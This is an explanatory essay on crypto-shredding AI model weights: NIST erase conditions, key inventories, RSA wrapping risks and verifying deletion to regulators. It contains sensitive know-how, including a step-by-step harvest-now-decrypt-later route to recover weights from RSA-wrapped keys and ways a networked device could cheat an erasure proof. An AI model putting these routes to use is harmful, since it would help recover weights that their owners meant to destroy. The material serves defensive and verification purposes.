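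A developer could adapt the changing master key to its HSM backups by encrypting each backup under a new key and destroying the previous key. Soon after a model's root key was deleted from the HSM, it would also be unrecoverable from all the old backups. The developer would have to rely on the latest backup alone, because the earlier ones would be unreadable.

### NIST's conditions, applied to a checkpoint

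Crypto-shredding is now a standard way to erase storage. According to NIST, the 2025 revision of its guidelines, which replaced the 2014 edition, widens the range of keys that an owner may destroy and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device are potentially acceptable. The wording below comes from the July 2025 draft unless otherwise noted.

| Condition | What it requires of a checkpoint | How a developer could fail it |
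|---|---|---|
| Encrypted before first storage | Training software encrypts the file before any disk receives it | The software writes a readable file to a local disk, then uploads an encrypted copy |
| Strong cipher | Every layer, including the wrapping, is too strong to break | A strong data key wrapped under a weaker key |
| Every key copy known | The inventory lists each root key, replica and backup | An administrator made an HSM backup that nobody recorded |
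| None exported | The readable key never left the hardware, or the owner can account for each copy that did | Someone kept the original of an imported key |

On the first condition, NIST advises against relying on cryptographic erase if someone turned encryption on after storing sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether that happened. A developer that began encrypting its checkpoints halfway through a training run would have to wipe or physically destroy the disks that held the earlier ones.

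According to the draft, the effort needed to read the data without the key is set by whichever is weaker, the key or the cipher as the software applies it. BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software, says the final version requires at least 128 bits of strength for generating and wrapping keys as well as for the cipher.

A newer rule limits how much data one key should encrypt. Most self-encrypting drives use a form of AES called XTS. SNIA's *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (2026), a presentation from a storage-industry association, reports that the 2025 standard for XTS recommends at most 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) per key and requires at most 256 tebibytes. Earlier versions set practically no limit but warned that encrypting a lot of data under one key made it easier to attack.

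Model files are large enough for this to matter. A 14-terabyte checkpoint is 12.7 tebibytes, so it would need 13 data keys to follow the recommendation. The fifty checkpoints in the earlier example total 637 tebibytes, which exceeds the mandatory limit if one XTS key covers them all. Using more data keys doesn't make destruction harder, since one root key can wrap them all.

For the third and fourth conditions, the draft requires the owner to know where the keys are and be able to erase them there. It advises against trusting encryption software that stores its keys in ordinary files. If the owner isn't confident that every copy of the keys has been destroyed, NIST recommends combining cryptographic erase with another method. For model weights, that would mean also deleting the encrypted files wherever the owner can reach them.

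NIST also prefers erasing a whole device to erasing part of it, because data can end up outside the part that a key covers. A developer that destroys one model's key but keeps its other models is using the less reliable method. Before relying on it, the developer should search the storage protected by the remaining keys for copies of the model it meant to erase.

### Finding and destroying every copy of the key

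A developer's search would cover at least these places:

| Copy | Where to look | How to destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | The KMS, including every old version | Schedule deletion and let the waiting period end |
| Replicas | The KMS in every other region | Delete each one separately |
| HSM backups | Backup storage, spare HSMs, recovery files | Delete the backup, or the key that encrypts it |
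| Imported original | The machine that generated it, safes, offline drives | Wipe or physically destroy whatever holds it |
| Escrowed copy or threshold shares | Each outside holder | Have the holder destroy it and confirm in writing |
| Readable data keys | Serving machines, attached disks, the developer's own software | Stop the machines, detach the disks and clear the caches |

The keys in the last row are easy to overlook because they aren't copies of the root key. But if one survives in a crash report or a saved image of a machine's memory, it could still be used to decrypt its file after the root key is destroyed.

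With a threshold scheme, the developer doesn't have to destroy every share. If any three of five shares can rebuild the key, destroying three leaves two, which reveal nothing about the key. Before counting on this, the developer has to be sure that nobody ever rebuilt the key and saved it.

The deletion waiting period largely settles the order, because the developer can use it to deal with the other copies:

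1. Disable the root keys and stop every machine that runs the model. Save the logs under an unrelated key.
2. Search the logs for every backup, export, replica and import in the key's lifetime, and add what turns up to the list.
3. Schedule the deletion of every root key and replica. AWS won't delete the primary copy of a multi-region key until its replicas have gone, so they should go first.
4. Clear the readable data keys.
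5. Destroy the copies outside the KMS, including imported originals, HSM backups and escrowed shares.
6. When the waiting period ends, confirm that the KMS has deleted the keys, then delete the encrypted files.

If staff discover in the second step that a working system depends on the key, they can still stop. After the third step, they have at least a week at AWS to notice a mistake, but the fifth step removes the fallback. The developer should therefore get final approval before the fifth step, even though the KMS key will survive a little longer.

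The final NIST guidelines call for erasing keys by zeroization, as defined in an international standard for cryptographic hardware. Zeroization means the hardware overwrites the key so that nobody can retrieve it. Deleting a key's entry from a list isn't enough if the key remains in memory.

Double encryption gives the developer some protection against a copy it has missed. Write the data key as *D* and the two wrapping keys as *K*₁ and *K*₂. The stored wrapped key is

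*W* = *E*(*K*₂, *E*(*K*₁, *D*))

where *E*(*K*, *x*) means *x* encrypted under *K*. Someone who has *K*₂ but not *K*₁ can remove the outer layer, but what remains is still *D* encrypted under a missing key. Someone with only *K*₁ can't remove even the outer layer. Destroying every copy of either key is therefore enough.

Destroying both keys is still worthwhile. If each key independently had a 5% chance of surviving somewhere, both would survive only 0.25% of the time. This works only if every wrapped copy of the data key was wrapped under both keys. Suppose a developer wrapped its data keys under a training key in January and added the family key in June. A backup from March would hold data keys wrapped only under the training key, so destroying the family key alone wouldn't affect them.

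The developer should keep a record as it goes, because there will be nothing left to examine afterwards. BitRaser lists the details to be recorded for cryptographic erase under the final guidelines, including the device, the encryption settings, how staff handled the keys, and any errors. Each erased item also gets a certificate naming the tool, the method and the people who checked the result. For a model, the certificate would identify each key and the checksums of the encrypted files that depended on it. It should also list any copies that staff looked for and couldn't find.

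### Why nobody can search for a 256-bit key

If every copy of a 256-bit symmetric key is gone, an attacker who has the encrypted weights could still try every possible key. There are 2^256 of them, or about 1.2 × 10^77. Suppose the attacker has a billion machines, each testing a trillion keys a second. Together they test 10^21 keys a second, and on average they find the right one halfway through the list:

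(5.8 × 10^76) ÷ 10^21 = 5.8 × 10^55 seconds

That is about 2 × 10^48 years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Machines a million times faster would still need about 2 × 10^42 years.

A large quantum computer would speed up the search for the key, but not enough to make it practical. The best known quantum method, Grover's algorithm, takes roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, here about 2^128 or 3 × 10^38 steps. At a billion steps a second, this would take about 10^22 years. A million quantum computers would be only about a thousand times faster than one, because the method does not split efficiently across machines.

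These calculations hold only if the key was truly random and the cipher can't be broken faster than by trying every key. If a faulty generator could produce only a trillion different keys, one machine from the example would find the right one in a second. Partly to avoid such faults, NIST tells US agencies to use hardware and software that independent laboratories have tested.

In 1996, Boneh and Lipton worried that the cipher might not stay secure for as long as the tapes lasted, so they suggested longer keys than usual, such as a 224-bit key made by applying triple DES twice. Aikebaier builds the same concern into a formal test of erasure. After the key is destroyed, an attacker who has everything that survives must be unable to tell which of two messages the owner encrypted. The definition also accounts for how long the cipher is likely to last. Aikebaier proves that a design that only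 delays decryption can't count as erasure, and lists security against quantum computers as an open problem.

### Data keys wrapped with RSA

Azure's disks are a weaker case. Microsoft encrypts the data on a managed disk with a 256-bit AES data key, then encrypts that data key with the customer's RSA key of 2,048, 3,072 or 4,096 bits. RSA uses a public key to encrypt and a different, private key to decrypt. The public key contains a number *N*, the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who factors *N* to find those primes can calculate the private key.

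A destroyed AES key leaves no trace from which to calculate it, but a destroyed RSA private key leaves *N*. If RSA of that size were ever broken, someone who had prepared could open the disk:

1. Before the destruction, the attacker copies the encrypted disk, the wrapped data key and the public key.
2. Years later, the attacker factors *N* and calculates the private key.
3. The private key unwraps the data key, and the data key decrypts the weights.

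This is an inference from how Azure wraps keys, not a recorded attack. The first step would be hard for most outsiders because Azure's storage service itself handles the wrapped data key. The most likely attackers are an intruder inside Microsoft's systems, a dishonest employee, or a government that can demand the data. A developer that wraps its own data keys with RSA and stores them in the same folder as the files is more exposed, because a thief who copies the folder gets both.

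Factoring advanced quickly in 2026, after the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. *New RSA number factored* compares its strength to that of a 74-bit symmetric key. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with the company's model Claude (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Weis (2026) published both primes in *RSA-896*, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

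Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (the work of one GPU for 30 years). *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors attacks on RSA, attributes the year's records to faster engineering, not to new mathematics. It estimates the difficulty of larger keys from the approximate running time of the best method in general use:

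exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

This gives about 2^82 for RSA-896 and 2^117 for a 2,048-bit key. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to Azure's larger key sizes.

| RSA key size | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 3.5 × 10^10 times | 10^12 |
| 3,072 bits | 10^17 times | 4 × 10^18 |
| 4,096 bits | 3 × 10^22 times | 9 × 10^23 |

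Ten million GPUs would need about 100,000 years to break a 2,048-bit key. The website warns that its formula ignores memory limits and other practical bottlenecks, so the figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. A large company could already break 1,024-bit keys, which Azure disks don't accept. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that AI agents working with cryptographers had found two ways to further cut the cost of attacking these keys, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

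But the table assumes that attackers keep using the same method, and that assumption now looks less safe. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer public-key methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

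The new standards replace public-key methods such as RSA, so an owner should allow for RSA being among the weakened methods. "No immediate threat" is also less reassuring for a model whose key has been destroyed than for a bank payment, because the model may have to stay unreadable for decades.

A 2,048-bit RSA key is arguably too weak for cryptographic erase. *Is RSA broken?* rates it at about 112 bits of security, below the 128-bit minimum that BitRaser reports. A 3,072-bit key meets the minimum by NIST's usual estimate, but a quantum computer would threaten both sizes. The website cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than a million imperfect qubits could break RSA-2048. The largest number it lists as factored on quantum hardware is 21. NIST plans to discourage RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035.

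Changing the wrapping later protects only the copies the owner still controls. Eisele demonstrates this with a small program that switches from RSA to ML-KEM, a post-quantum method. After the switch, the previous week's file still opens with its original RSA key. An attacker who copied an RSA-wrapped data key in 2026 can wait as long as it takes to break RSA.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on the type of mathematical structure that ML-KEM relies on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of cryptographers, says the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than earlier attacks did, and those were already far beyond practical reach. The group expects improved attacks, though it is unclear whether they will threaten real systems. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum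 methods, choosing the highest security level each application supports, and combining methods that rest on different mathematics.

An owner who may want to destroy a model permanently can avoid most of this by using only symmetric keys. Many cloud root keys, including those AWS uses to issue data keys, are already symmetric. On Azure, the developer could encrypt the weights before writing them to the disk, using a data key wrapped under a symmetric key in an HSM. Someone who broke the disk's RSA key would then find only encrypted weights. However, if the data key is sent to the machines over a connection protected only by RSA, an eavesdropper who records the traffic could recover the key later.

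### Showing an outsider that the key is gone

A regulator or treaty partner may want evidence that a model no longer exists. Cryptographic erase is awkward to prove because the encrypted files look the same before and after. NIST says that because the data stays untouched, assurance has to come from following the recommended steps. The January 2026 SNIA presentation, in which both of the NIST guidelines' named authors took part, listed what constitutes "proof" of sanitization among the field's open questions.

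The easiest evidence to obtain is the key service's log, which can show who scheduled the deletion, that nobody cancelled it and when the service deleted the key. An outsider with direct access to the log doesn't have to rely on extracts chosen by the developer. But the cloud provider writes the log, so when the provider is also the developer, as Google is, the outsider has to trust the company being inspected. The log also doesn't cover copies of the key that were never in the service, such as the original of an imported key.

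Many HSMs can sign an attestation, a statement about a key that outsiders can trace to the HSM's manufacturer. The attestation might confirm that the HSM generated the key itself and won't release it in readable form. Outsiders need the attestation from when the key is created, because an HSM can't attest to a key it no longer has. If the attestation was true from the start, they only need to look for copies in the HSMs and their backups. They then need a record of every backup, since an encrypted backup restored to another HSM is a working copy of the key.

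Inspectors can also watch the destruction. They could check the serial numbers of the HSMs and backup devices against the inventory, then watch the devices being zeroized and ground up. This would be strong evidence that the key can't be recovered from those devices, but it doesn't rule out a copy made earlier, so a careful inspector would also want to attend the ceremony at which the key is created.

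An outsider who holds one of the keys needs much less proof. Under double encryption, a regulator that controls the outer key can destroy it without relying on anyone else. If the regulator generated that key in its own HSM and never backed it up, it knows that destroying the key made every file wrapped under it unreadable, so the developer doesn't have to prove anything about its own key.

Two rival governments could use the same arrangement with one key each. Either could then lock the model permanently by destroying its own key, and be certain that it had worked, but either could also do so by mistake or out of spite. A threshold scheme reduces that danger, but no single holder can then be certain that the model is locked. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a government would have to know that three shares were gone, and it could be sure only of its own.

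Destroying the outer key works only if the data key has not leaked during normal use. A dishonest developer could save the data key while loading the weights and decrypt the files after the regulator had destroyed the outer key. Attested key release would make this harder.

### Proofs of secure erasure

Machines that ran the model need a different kind of evidence, because they held the weights in readable form. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed one in 2010, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. They had small embedded devices in mind, and their idea was to make the device fill its whole memory with something new, leaving no room for anything old. The exchange works as follows:

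1. The verifier, who knows how much memory the device has, sends it that much random data.
2. The device writes the data over everything in its memory.
3. The device calculates a short checksum of the whole memory, using the last part of the random data as a key, and returns it.
4. The verifier does the same calculation on its own copy of the data and compares the results.

The device can't calculate the checksum as the data arrives and then discard the data, because it doesn't have the checksum's key until the end. It can't compress the data either, because the data is random. If it secretly keeps *s* bits of its old contents, it has no room for *s* bits of the new data and has to guess them, with a 1 in 2^*s* chance of being right. Hiding even a 256-bit key would therefore almost certainly fail, provided the checksum is also too long to guess.

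Sending enough data to fill a server with 1.5 terabytes of accelerator memory, 2 terabytes of ordinary memory and 30 terabytes of local disks would take nearly seven and a half hours over a 10-gigabit connection. In 2011, Stefan Dziembowski, Tomasz Kazana and Daniel Wichs described functions that avoid sending most of this data. The verifier sends a short starting value, and the device has to overwrite its memory to calculate the answer.

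A networked device could cheat by copying the weights to another machine, passing the test and copying them back. It could also have the other machine calculate the answers. Most early designs therefore assumed that the device was isolated during the test. In 2024, Sergiu Bursuc, Reynaldo Gil-Pons, Sjouke Mauw and Rolando Trujillo-Rasua replaced this with a milder assumption, that communication with an outside helper is relatively slow. The verifier can then detect outside help from the timing of the answers, but can't stop someone from copying the weights to another machine before the test begins.

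For AI servers, physically disconnecting the network would be the simplest precaution. Inspectors would also have to confirm how much memory the servers have, since a hidden drive of a few terabytes could hold the entire model. Accelerators, network cards and storage controllers have their own memory, and the test has to cover any of it that could hold a key or a useful part of the weights. Applying the method to a whole data centre is an extrapolation from much smaller devices.

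Even so, the method complements key destruction well, because it deals with readable copies on machines that the inspectors can reach.

### Readable copies that nobody declared

Neither method can show that no readable copy exists elsewhere. The 4-bit version of the invented trillion-parameter model fits on a single portable drive. If an employee had saved a decrypted copy to such a drive, the logs, attestations and memory tests could all be genuine and that copy would still exist. The developer might not know about the drive, so even a sincere promise that no copies remain wouldn't rule one out.

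Inspectors can only make such a copy less likely, and most of the evidence has to come from before the deletion. This is another reason to keep weights in a few known data centres, as the 2025 paper on verifying international AI agreements proposes. Inspectors who have watched every site since training began can compare the deletion with a full history of the copies, but those who arrive a year later can verify only the destruction of the copies that the developer declares.

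The draft SL5 standard would supply some of that history through its inventory of physical media and its hardware limit on outgoing data. At a hypothetical limit of 10 kilobytes a second, sending out the 500-gigabyte version would take about 19 months, and sending a quarter of it would take almost five. If the developer destroyed the model within a year of training it, inspectors could rule out a complete network leak of that version, as long as the limit had worked throughout. They would still need searches and the media inventory to rule out a copy taken off the site on a drive.

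The 2025 proposal for "model locking" in AI chips could also make deletion easier to verify. The outside body that issues the decryption keys could destroy them, and if the chips had never released readable weights, there would be no undeclared readable copy to find. This would work only if the chips could resist physical attack by their owner, and it remains doubtful that they can.

An agreement to delete a model would also have to address what the developer keeps. A developer that still had the training data, the code and enough computing power could train a similar model. Inspectors would have to watch for a new training run, because evidence about the old weights or their keys would not reveal one.
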